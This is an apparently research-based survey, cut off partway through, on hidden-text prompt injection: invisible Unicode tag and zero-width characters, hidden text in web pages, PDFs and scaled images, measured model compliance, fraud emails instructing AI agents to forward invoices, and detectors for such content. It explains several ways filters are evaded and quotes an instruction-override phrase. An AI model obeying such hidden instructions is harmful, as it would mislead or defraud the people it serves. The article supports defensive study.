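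The table compares these with Language Log's pair of brackets and the English word "funding" with an invisible tag space inside it. The flagging and stripping rules cover all tag and zero-width characters. The allowlist contains the Latin and Persian alphabets, punctuation and single emoji.

| Input | Match and flag | Strip | Allowlist | Valid sequences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag of Scotland | False alarm | Black flag | Wrongly rejected | Accepted |
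| Family emoji | False alarm | Three separate people | Wrongly rejected | Accepted |
| *Mi-khaham* | False alarm | Misspelt word | Wrongly rejected | Accepted |
| Brackets with hidden name | Flagged | Empty brackets | Rejected | Flagged |
| "Funding" with a tag space | Flagged | Normal word | Rejected | Flagged |

Adding the missing characters to the allowlist would not fix the problem. An allowlist checks each character separately, so if it accepts the tag letters needed for the Scottish flag, it also accepts them between the brackets. Only the last rule gets all five inputs right, because it considers the neighbouring characters.

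Stripping invisible characters does the least harm when a system keeps the original text for people and sends only the cleaned copy to the model. The model would lose little if stripping turned a flag emoji into a black flag or left a verb misspelt. If the system also stores or displays the cleaned copy, it damages the user's text.

### Normalisation and repeated cleaning

Many programs already apply Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent versions of a text to a single form. The letter é, for example, can be one code point or an e followed by a separate accent, and the standard forms NFC and NFD each make the two versions identical. NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that Unicode treats as variants of ordinary ones, such as the no-break space and the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting.

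None of these four forms removes tag characters, zero-width characters, variation selectors or direction controls. A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, deletes all of them, but it also converts the text to lower case because it is meant for comparing strings. When Microsoft advises defenders to "normalize before you match", it means removing or replacing invisible characters before searching for keywords, which is broader than applying the standard forms.

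AWS also documents a case in which one round of stripping can leave tag characters behind. Java stores each tag character as two halves, called surrogates. If an input contains a stray half on either side of a complete tag character, the rule deletes the complete character, and the two stray halves join to form a new tag character. The rule misses it because it has already passed that point in the text.

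AWS solves this by repeating the cleaning until the text stops changing and deleting stray halves. Python stores each code point whole, so one pass is enough there. The Python sample still removes stray halves because AWS found that many models can rejoin adjacent ones.

The Java sample also has a flaw. It looks for stray surrogates by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, but some complete characters have the same last 16 bits as a surrogate. It would therefore delete most of SignWriting, a script for writing sign languages, and tests on English text alone would not reveal the error.

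### What the rules miss

Any list of invisible characters is likely to be incomplete. Li and colleagues tested all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories by displaying them in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They judged 130 to be invisible, but stress that the result depends on the program. Tag characters probably make up most of the 130, since 97 of the 235 are tag characters. The test did not cover the 256 variation selectors, which are usually invisible, because Unicode puts them in a different category. A rule based only on the two tested categories would miss them too.

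Some characters are visible only in certain places. A soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks where a word may break and appears only if the word breaks there. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a phishing email that broke up the words in its subject line with soft hyphens, which Outlook and most other email programs usually do not show.

A rule can also list every invisible character and still miss them because it checks the wrong copy of the text. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that a filter may inspect a cleaned or rendered version and correctly find nothing wrong with it, while the model gets the original code points, including the invisible ones.

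Converting the text after the check can cause the same problem. When Li and colleagues posted their 130 characters on four large websites and collected them again, Reddit had changed all of them into an escaped form, which spells out a character's number in ordinary letters and digits. LinkedIn had done the same to 105. A search for the original code points would miss these. If a later step in the system turns the escaped forms back into characters, the model receives the characters the rule was supposed to catch. The rule should therefore run last, on exactly the text that goes to the tokenizer.

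PDFs carry far fewer of these characters. When Li and colleagues wrote the 130 characters to a PDF in one font and extracted the text, only 20 remained, and with Helvetica only two did. Hidden text in PDFs more often consists of ordinary letters that the page layout conceals, so a search for unusual code points cannot find them.

### Can models follow invisible instructions?

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five models decoded and followed invisible instructions. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to reply with a particular wrong answer. The instruction was written either in tag characters or in a code made from two zero-width characters. Some prompts gave no hint that the hidden text existed, some named the code points, and some fully explained how to decode them. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool that let the model execute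 Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

| Model | Complied without tools | Complied with tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

A model that can run code can decode hidden text simply by converting numbers to letters. The models also differed in which encoding they could read. With tools and hints, Opus followed every instruction written in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of these but followed about 70% of those written in zero-width characters. A rule that covers only tag characters would have done almost nothing to protect GPT-5.2.

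These averages include many prompts that helped the model decode the text. Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, rates ranged from 0 to 11%. Someone who controls only a web page or an email cannot add decoding rules to the system prompt, so Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models are able to decode.

That attacker can still put a hint in the page or email. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that a short visible request to decode the hidden text made an attack on Amazon's coding assistant more reliable. So the rates without hints may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, although a person or a filter could notice the visible request.

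Graves also compared a plain request with one that included an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the second version, while Sonnet complied more often. Sonnet's increase could be due entirely to extra help, because the second version always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain request appear to include prompts with no hint. The same imbalance strengthens the finding for Opus and GPT-5.2, which complied less despite having more help.

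All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Tag characters in email campaigns

In the largest known use of tag characters by criminals, senders put single invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to evade filters that search for those words. Most of the messages advertised business loans, and the hidden characters were not used to instruct AI. On 9 February 2026, the number of emails that matched Microsoft's rule rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. It peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high until mid-May.

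The campaign accounted for about 96% of everything the rule flagged, so a match in this period was strong evidence of abuse. But Microsoft's other checks, such as sender and link reputation, caught over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. The rule was mainly useful for revealing the campaign, and it stopped being useful when the senders dropped the technique and continued the campaign without it.

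Microsoft's email filter can also take a picture of a message and read it with OCR, which recovers the word "funding" intact. This method would not detect hidden instructions, because they do not appear in the picture.

Instructions in tag characters have since appeared in fraud. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a 26 October 2026 report on an invoice fraud campaign aimed at AI agents that handle email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000. Each email also instructed the recipient's AI agent to forward the invoice to an address that looked like part of the accounts department. The senders wrote this instruction in tag characters and placed it inside an invisible part of the page, so either a Unicode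 rule or a layout rule could have caught it.

Trent does not say how many emails there were and does not report any agent forwarding one. This campaign and the one GitHub README in which Nakibly and Babo found invisible instructions are therefore poor evidence that such instructions are common, but they show that people outside research use them. Email is also an easier place to try them, because anyone can send a message to a stranger's inbox, whereas a repository's owners control its README.

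### Who should remove them?

In 2025, security researchers and technology companies disagreed about whether model developers or application developers should strip tag characters. On 18 September, the security company FireTail reported to Google that the Gemini assistant would accept instructions in invisible characters. BeyondMachines reported that Google declined to fix this and classified it as social engineering, an attack that works by deceiving a person.

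That description fits a user who has been tricked into pasting a prompt. It fits an email agent less well, because the agent fetches the message itself, so nobody has to be tricked.

Other companies fixed their own applications. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how Sourcegraph fixed its coding agent, and says many applications have the same weakness when they use a model that understands invisible instructions, such as Claude. The same researcher had advised Amazon in July 2025 to strip tag characters from all input before its coding assistant processed it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives its customers similar advice and leaves them to add the code.

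A model company could protect every application at once by filtering hidden text in the tokenizer. Graves argues that this would be the most robust defence, because the model would never receive the text. Removing tag characters, except in the three flags that use them, would barely affect ordinary users. But Graves warns that stripping all zero-width characters would break Indian scripts and emoji, and an application's builder is better placed to know which languages its users write.

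By late 2026, application builders still could not assume that someone else had removed invisible characters. Graves's tests showed that several models could decode them when accessed directly, and Li and colleagues found that the public chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. In September 2026, Microsoft advised defenders to strip them before an AI assistant reads an email. When Sublime tested the invoice fraud emails on several models a month later, some omitted the hidden text from their responses, some repeated it in their summaries, and others identified the attack and recommended reporting it.

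## How can hidden text in web pages and PDFs be found?

A program can look for hidden text by checking the size, colour, position and other properties of each piece of text against a list of rules, or by comparing the text extracted from a file with the words on the displayed page. Rules are fast, but each one covers only certain ways of hiding text. Comparison can work however the text is hidden, but it takes longer, and errors in reading the page cause false alarms. PhantomLint, a comparison tool, keeps false alarms rare by checking only passages that resemble one of ten suspicious phrases, so it would miss most of the hidden text that researchers have found in CVs.

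### Rules for web pages

The HTML of a web page contains its text, and style settings written in a language called CSS determine how that text looks. The setting that hides a paragraph may be in a separate file, or a script may apply it after the page loads. A rule therefore works best on the page as a browser finally displays it. In their study of injections on the web, Khodayari and colleagues loaded pages in an automated Chrome browser and waited 30 seconds for scripts to run. They then located the injected text and counted it as hidden if it met any of these conditions:

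| Property | Counted as hidden if |
|---|---|
| Display setting | The page tells the browser not to show the element |
| Element size | Its width or height is 1 pixel or less |
| Clipping | The page cuts the text out of view |
| Text size | The type is 1 pixel or smaller |
| Contrast | The contrast ratio with the background is below 4.5 |
| Opacity | It is 0, so the text is fully transparent |
| Position | The text is outside the visible part of the window |
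| Occlusion | Another element covers the text |
| Stacking order | The text is on a layer behind the page |

To test for occlusion, the program uses the browser to find the topmost element at the text's position. If that element is not the one containing the text, it is covering the text.

The contrast ratio runs from 1, for identical colours, to 21, for black on white. Mid-grey text (RGB 119, 119, 119) has a ratio of 4.48 on a white page, so the rule would count it as hidden, although most people could read it easily.

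*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser extension that uses fewer conditions. It blocks text if its opacity is below 0.1, its size is close to zero or its position is outside the window. The check took about 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 288 for the language model that examined the text the rule let through. About 240 of the 1,000 test samples used CSS to hide text, but the rule blocked only 89 samples in total, so it caught at most 37% of the CSS attacks. Some of these attacks put text behind other elements, which none of the three conditions covers.

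Many pages hide text for ordinary reasons. A drop-down menu stays hidden until someone opens it, and some labels exist only for screen readers. A rule that flagged any text outside the window would also flag everything below the first screen, so Lan and Kaul's extension is meant to distinguish text that a reader can scroll to from text placed far off the page.

HTML comments need no threshold, because browsers never display them. A rule only has to exclude comments that a page shows on purpose, such as those in a programming tutorial. Nakibly and Babo therefore skipped anything inside a code block, which GitHub displays as written. They also ignored hidden passages of fewer than four characters. In README files, they looked for white text inside mathematical formulas as well, because GitHub lets authors choose a formula's colour.

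All these rules have to run before text extraction, because extractors usually ignore styling. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, found this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in a visible note. Extraction removed two of the hidden instructions, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, although a person could see only one of them. The assistants in Saxton's test answered the question about bins and ignored the instructions.

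Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page to another format may remove or alter an injection, so a check on one version may not apply to the version the model receives.

A system can also delete hidden elements without deciding whether they are malicious. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up web content before answering, reports that this kind of cleaning made models less likely to follow injected instructions. But the cleaning may also remove useful text, causing the system's search to miss relevant passages.

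### Rules for PDFs

A program can check a PDF for several ways of hiding text:

- a render mode that tells the viewer to draw neither the inside nor the outline of the letters;
- white letters on a white page, or type too small to read;
- coordinates outside the displayed page;
- a layer that the file switches off;
- a font that draws the wrong shapes, or no shapes at all.

For their study of CVs, Zhang and colleagues used four checks with published thresholds. One flagged type smaller than 4 points. Another flagged text whose colour was too close to its background. It treated the red, green and blue values of each colour as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between them:

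d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

The rule flagged any distance below 15. White has three values of 255, so near-white text with three values of 250 is √75, or about 8.7, away from it and is flagged. The mid-grey text that failed the contrast test is about 236 away, so the rule does not flag it. Studies with such different thresholds count different text as hidden, so their totals are hard to compare.

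The other two checks measured the rendered page. The program rendered the region where the text should be and calculated the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness. A value below 3.0 meant the region was almost uniform, with no readable letters. The program also flagged text if fewer than 1.5% of the pixels in its region differed from the background. These checks can catch text that is transparent or drawn in an invisible render mode without a separate rule for each.

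Flagging every use of the invisible render mode would cause many false alarms, because scanned documents commonly use it for their searchable text. Zhang and colleagues reduced these by having a language model judge the excerpts their rules flagged. Only about 2% of CVs needed this second stage, which kept the cost low.

Some extraction tools return off-page text and text in switched-off layers, and others do not. Murray found that pdftotext, a common tool, did not return text in switched-off layers or outside the page's outer boundary, but ChatGPT could read both. A check that relied on pdftotext would therefore have missed text that the model received. PhantomLint enlarges the page boundaries and switches on all the layers before it extracts any text.

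Some systems remove the hidden text their rules find. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes one that strips white-on-white text, zero-size type and four kinds of zero-width character from manuscripts before a model or a reviewer reads them. It logs what it removed and where, so an editor can investigate an attempted manipulation.

### When nothing on the page is hidden

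Altered fonts are harder to find with rules because the text can be black, full-sized and in the middle of the page. A PDF stores each character as a code. A viewer uses the code to find a shape in the font, while a program that extracts text looks up the code in a separate table that converts codes to Unicode. The shape and the Unicode character may not match, so a reader can see one word while the program extracts another.

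If the conversion table is missing, the extractor tries to identify each character from its name in the font, and if that fails, it may use the raw code. Programs differ in how they do this. The PDF standard separates display from extraction for good reasons, such as making documents searchable and accessible to screen readers, but it does not require the extracted text to match the displayed text.

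*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways in which what a user sees on a page can differ from what a model reads. Eleven involve hidden text. In the other 14, everything on the page is visible, but a text extractor may return different characters or put the words in a different order. For example, an extractor that reads a two-column page in the wrong order may attach an answer to the wrong question.

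Each of the 25 mismatches affected at least one of the 16 PDF tools tested. Adobe Acrobat was vulnerable to nine and Pdfium, a widely used open-source library, to 22. Seven commercial AI services then received documents whose extracted text contained a harmless false claim or a wrong answer. Each service repeated the false content for 12 to 21 of the mismatches. In 1,260 runs on otherwise matching documents without the mismatch, no service repeated it.

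The results depended heavily on the software that prepared the document for the model. Three Claude models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15 mismatches. These models receive an image of each page as well as its text, but they still did not reject text that was missing from the image.

Built-in filters helped with only a few methods. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool that advertises protection against hidden prompts, blocked tiny text, zero-height text and switched-off layers, which are three of the 11 kinds of hidden text. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's service stopped passing on tiny, zero-height and off-page text, but it remained vulnerable to 18 of the 25 mismatches, including those that substitute one visible character for another.

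Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for file features that make these mismatches possible. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds. The scanner's rules detected all 25 mismatches, but the researchers had written each rule for the example it was tested on. A match is not evidence of an attack, because the same features can also serve search and accessibility.

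### How PhantomLint compares text with the page

A comparison avoids the need for a rule for every hiding method. PhantomLint works in five steps:

1. It divides the document into short blocks of text and records where each block sits on the page.
2. It searches each block for suspicious phrases. A small language model measures how close each stretch of text is in meaning to ten listed phrases, such as "give a positive review".
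3. If it finds a match, it renders the part of the page that the block occupies.
4. It reads the resulting picture with OCR.
5. It lists the words in the block that are missing from the OCR output, and reports a hidden prompt if they overlap with the suspicious phrase.

PhantomLint compares the set of words in the block, T, with the set of words that OCR finds, O. The missing words are Δ = T \ O. If S is the set of suspicious words, PhantomLint raises an alarm only if at least one of them is missing, which means that S ∩ Δ is not empty. The table shows how this would work on three invented lines from a CV.

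| Extracted text | Visible on the page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Taught algebra. This candidate is well qualified." | "Taught algebra." | Flagged |
| "Taught algebra. This candidate is well qualified." | Both sentences | Passed |
| "Taught algebra. Python, Java, SQL." | "Taught algebra." | Passed |

The second line passes because nothing is missing from the page. The third line contains hidden text, but PhantomLint never renders it because the text does not resemble any of the listed phrases.

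PhantomLint renders a small region because, if it read the whole page at once, a visible copy of a phrase could make a hidden copy seem visible too. Off-page text is easy to detect this way because its region contains no picture and OCR finds no words.

OCR can also read text that people cannot see. Tesseract, the OCR program that PhantomLint uses, could read letters with colour values of 254 on a white background of 255. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast regions before running OCR, so that Tesseract does not pick up text too faint for a person to see.

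### What PhantomLint found

Murray first made 26 test files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that together covered nine ways of hiding text. PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in every file, including those with a malicious font that drew a blank for every character.

The next test used 119 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers, that contained prompts. The prompt was hidden in 113 documents and visible in six. PhantomLint found at least part of every hidden prompt and flagged none of the visible ones.

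That perfect score probably overstates how well the tool would do on an unselected set of documents. Seventeen of the papers came from an existing list, and Murray found the rest by searching Google for phrases known from hidden prompts. Several of these searches used wording close to PhantomLint's own list. The test was therefore less likely to include hidden prompts with unusual wording, which the tool is more likely to miss.

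To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly. In two, OCR had misread letters outside the English alphabet, and the third contained a long passage in very small type. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted submissions, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray does not report manually checking the papers that passed, so the test shows how rare PhantomLint's false alarms are but not how many prompts it missed.

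The phrase list is probably a major reason for the low false alarm rate. OCR often misreads unusual characters, but PhantomLint ignores these errors unless they overlap with a suspicious phrase. Without the list, the tool could find any hidden text, but it would also have to handle many more OCR errors.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. The real documents with prompts took an average of 44 seconds each because many were short CVs. These times may suit a conference or an employer, but not an assistant that has to answer straight away.

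### Using a vision model for the comparison

Comparing the extracted text with the page images, without relying on a phrase list, could also find the hidden lists of skills that dominate the CV data. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving both to a vision-language model. The model looked for words missing from the images and judged whether someone had hidden them deliberately.

They compared this method with their rules on 62,029 CVs, using GPT-5 as the model for both.

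| | Rules, then a language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVs flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Estimated precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per CV | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per CV | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

The vision model's flags were correct more often than the rules' flags, but it found fewer manipulated CVs. Based on the researchers' manual checks, the two methods together found about 724. The rules found 94% of these and the vision model found 77%. Both percentages would be lower if both methods missed some manipulated CVs.

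The two methods were most reliable when they agreed. The researchers checked 100 of the 517 CVs that both had flagged, and all 100 contained deliberately hidden text. The flag was correct for 60 of 100 CVs flagged by the rules alone and 41 of 85 flagged by the vision model alone. The vision model's errors often came from reporting that visible text was missing. It also struggled with long documents, and some CVs of more than 20 pages timed out and were left out of the comparison. Checking one page at a time could reduce this problem but would require more calls to the model.

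For a large collection, the rules are the better first check because they are cheaper. The researchers estimated that screening about 200,000 CVs would cost $20 with the rules and $2,680 with the vision model. The company that supplied the data, hireEZ, has added both methods to its product.

A service can also avoid the comparison by giving its model only images of the pages. Hidden text then never reaches the model, but the service does not learn that anyone tried to hide it. In Liu and Ming's tests, Google's Gemini web chat seemed to work this way for short documents. None of the 25 mismatches affected it in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages.

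With 120 pages, 21 of them did. The service had apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps to save money, and did not tell the user. Someone who tested only short files would have concluded that the service was safe.

### Hidden text that sounds innocent

Hidden text can change what a model does without containing anything that looks like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with two algebra quizzes that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The PDF of one quiz also had hidden text containing a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and several requests addressed to AI, such as one to reveal which model was solving the quiz.

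Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each received both quizzes in separate sessions, with a request to prepare a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when the quiz included it, and both noted that it did not appear on the printed page. Claude wrote that it included the problem for completeness. Neither carried out the other hidden requests that Howard checked for, and Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions.

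Howard's experiment shows that a model can recognise an obvious injection and still do extra work because a hidden request fits the task. Howard ran each model only once on each quiz, so the results cannot show how often this happens. The ICML trap relied on the same weakness to get two extra phrases into a review.

PhantomLint's default list would probably miss the sixth problem, because an equation resembles none of its phrases. A rule that checks how the text is drawn could find it, as could comparing all the extracted text with what is visible on the page. In a quiz, any problem that appears only in the extracted text is suspicious, however ordinary it sounds.

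### Testing detectors on matched files

A detector can score well without recognising injected text if the harmful and harmless files in a test differ in other ways. If every injected file had come from one PDF program, for instance, a classifier could learn to recognise the program. CrackedPDFs, the benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, includes matched harmless controls to prevent this.

The benchmark uses one-page documents, such as invoices, course notes and business memos, generated from 14 templates. It also includes copies that look the same on the page but contain hidden instructions, along with harmless copies of the same documents. It has 4,983 base documents and 29,322 files, of which 9,774 contain hidden instructions. All versions of a document stay together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector cannot pass the test by remembering a document from training.

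The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones.

| Detector | Evidence used | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Rule baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, the text-only classifier, found only a quarter of the injections. Classifiers trained with logistic regression and XGBoost, two standard methods, used features such as off-page coordinates, render modes and font sizes. The hybrid detector combined such features with the extracted text.

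The word-frequency model scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rightly discounted the result. They had wrapped every hidden instruction in a fixed marker to check that the injection had worked. They found that the words the model relied on most included parts of this marker and other artificial phrases. A real attacker would not include them, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of how well the model would work on real documents. The researchers removed the markers from the text before giving it to the hybrid detector.

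Training the hybrid detector on randomly assigned labels lowered its ROC-AUC to 0.507, about what guessing would give. This makes it unlikely that a simple error in the test produced the earlier high score. The detector could still have relied on a shortcut, such as a clue present only in the injected files, because that clue would also stop working when the labels were random.

The hybrid detector's score follows from four counts:

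| | Injected | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 971 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,868 |

Its precision was 971/1,049, or 92.6%, and its recall was 971/973, or 99.8%. F1 is therefore (2 × 971) / (2 × 971 + 78 + 2) = 0.960, as the researchers report.

Its false positive rate was 4.0%, about 44 times PhantomLint's rate on the ICML papers, although the two tests used very different files. A third of the files in this test contained an injection. If only 1% did, as in the CV study, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 20%, or four false alarms for every injection it caught.

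Nearly all the false alarms seem to have been on the matched controls. The detector made about 80 errors on the 973 matched pairs and exactly 80 on the full test set. If these were the same files, it wrongly flagged about 8% of the matched controls and almost none of the other harmless files, so a test without the controls would have made it look nearly perfect.

The detector did worse on some hiding methods that the researchers had left out of its training. For acrostics, in which certain letters of a text spell out a message, it scored the injected file above the harmless one in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. For another method, which the benchmark calls microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score because the threshold did not separate injected files from harmless ones.

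Such close matching required artificial documents, which limit what the results can show. Every file was a single page from a known generator, none were scans, and the hidden text was always instructions. Skills hidden in a CV might have quite different text features. The detector's reliance on those features may be the main problem, because models using only PDF structure did much worse.

### Few tests against attackers who adapt

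Researchers have mostly tested these methods against attackers who did not try to evade them. Murray used known ways of hiding text and did not test prompts reworded to avoid PhantomLint's list. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say that their benchmark does not cover adaptive attackers.

Lan and Kaul tested 300 attacks of three kinds, assuming an attacker who knew their defences in full. The browser rule blocked none of them. The later stages, a language model and a check on the agent's actions, stopped all but two.

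Only one of the three kinds of attack was designed to get past the visibility rule. The others used polite wording or sent data to an approved website, which a rule about hidden text could not be expected to stop. The result is therefore weak evidence about visibility rules in general, but it does show that a rule that blocked 13% of the attacks in an ordinary test could block none once the attacker had studied the system.

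### Pictures that change when they shrink

A check of a file's text cannot find words that are part of an image. OCR can miss them too if they become legible only after the system shrinks the image, as in the images Trail of Bits tested in 2025.

The underlying problem was known several years earlier. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering it and describes two early ways to detect manipulated images. Both rely on the fact that a normal photograph still shows the same scene when shrunk, while a manipulated one shows a different picture. A program can shrink the image, enlarge it again and measure how similar the result is to the original.

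Quiring and colleagues later detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. These figures do not cover attacks that change only part of the small picture.

Downscaling attacks can be simpler to prevent than to detect. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels when an image shrinks, completely stopped the attacks it studied and slowed processing by only a couple of percent. Some popular machine learning platforms were vulnerable by default. Five years later, Trail of Bits still found vulnerable products, so either those products lacked this protection or it did not stop the newer attacks.

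## How do detectors recognise an adversarially altered image?

Detectors of adversarial images all rely on the assumption that an image altered to mislead a model differs measurably from a natural one. In 2017 and 2018, researchers developed four main ways to look for that difference: training a second classifier on altered images, running statistical tests on pixels or on values inside the network, comparing a model's predictions before and after a small change to the image, and measuring how far an image is from a model of normal images. Most of the researchers reported good results against attackers who did not know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) later tested eight detectors under the same conditions. Seven caught over two-thirds of the altered handwritten digits, but only two did as well on small colour photographs.

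### Why altered images should be different

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial images follow a different distribution from the images the classifier learned from. If they followed the same distribution, the classifier would label them correctly, because it works well on that distribution. It labels them wrongly, so the distributions must differ, and a statistical test with enough images should reveal the difference.

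This argument does not show that a detector can tell whether a particular image has been altered. Even a good classifier mislabels some natural images, so a wrong label does not show that an image is unnatural. Two distributions can also differ overall but overlap so much that nobody can tell which one a single image came from. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports such an overlap in the values that a classifier computed internally for natural and altered images with the same label. It proposes training the system so that altered images form their own clusters.

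*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives a more modest explanation of why detection can work. Many different perturbations could fool a classifier on any given image. If an attack algorithm chooses among them consistently, its images share a pattern that a detector can learn. If this explanation is right, a detector may recognise images made by particular algorithms without recognising adversarial images in general. Most later results fit that view.

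### Classifiers trained on altered images

The most direct method is to collect natural and altered images and train a classifier to tell them apart. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network that takes the image itself as input. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to one of the middle layers of the main classifier, so that their detector worked on the features the classifier had already extracted. They built it in four steps:

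1. Train the main classifier on natural images as usual.
2. Use an attack algorithm to make an altered copy of every training image.
3. Freeze the main classifier, so that its accuracy on natural images stays the same.
4. Train the detector to output p(x), the probability that image x is adversarial.

The training in the last step minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the images:

L = −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

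Here y is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a natural one. If the detector assigns an altered image a 0.9 probability of being altered, the loss is 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags every image it scores as more likely altered than natural.

Metzen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They used equal numbers of natural and altered images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.3% to below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it to below 10%.

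They also used larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The detector was at least 85% accurate on these, except against the weakest version of one attack, where it did no better than chance. But a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack classified 78% of these images correctly, so the weak perturbations did leave a detectable pattern, which the first detector had not learned.

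Grosse and colleagues added an output class for altered images to the classifier itself. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, where the new class was the eleventh. They trained an ordinary classifier, altered the training images to fool it, and then trained a new classifier on both the original and altered images.

The new classifier caught 99.9% of images made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in a single step, when the attack strength was about the same as in training. It caught 83.8% of images made with a saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It put about 0.5% of natural digits in the extra class, and its accuracy on natural digits was 98.0% to 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original classifier.

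These figures depended on the attack used in training. When Grosse and colleagues trained the extra class only on fast-gradient images, it caught 9.6% of the saliency-map images, and the classifier mislabelled all the others. When they trained it on saliency-map images instead, it caught 96.6% of fast-gradient images at the usual strength and 77.2% of weaker ones.

Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry on CIFAR-10, where a detector trained on a strong, repeated version of the fast-gradient attack also worked on the simple version, but one trained on the simple version did not work on the repeated one. The size of the perturbation matters too. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a separate classifier that could not detect perturbations of a different size from those it was trained on, especially smaller ones.

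A defender using this method therefore needs altered images from every kind of attack that might occur, preferably including weak versions. Making them takes time, and the detector may still miss an unpublished attack.

### Statistical tests on pixels

Grosse and colleagues also tried a test that works directly on pixels and requires no knowledge of the classifier. It compares a set of n images known to be natural with a set of m suspicious ones, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

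MMD = max over f of [(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n − (f(z₁) + … + f(zₘ)) / m]

The x's are the natural images and the z's are the suspicious ones. Each function f turns an image into a number, and the maximum is taken over a large family of smooth functions. If both sets come from the same distribution, every such function should have a similar average on both. A large discrepancy means some function has very different averages on the two sets.

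To set the threshold, the researchers resampled the images 10,000 times to estimate how large the discrepancy would be by chance. They concluded that the sets differed if a discrepancy as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 50 fast-gradient images, the test detected the difference in all 200 trials. It needed 100 images for the saliency-map attack. An attack on decision trees that changed only about one pixel per digit went undetected even with 500 images.

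The test cannot identify which images in a set are altered, so it is of little use for screening uploads one at a time. It also detects differences unrelated to attacks. The discrepancy was 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits, 0.603 for fast-gradient images, and 1.021 for blurred digits. Carlini and Wagner found the test ineffective against images made with their stronger attack.

Other tests use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which natural images vary most. If v₁ is the most important direction, v₂ the next, and so on, then each image x has a coefficient for every direction:

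cₖ = vₖ · (x − μ)

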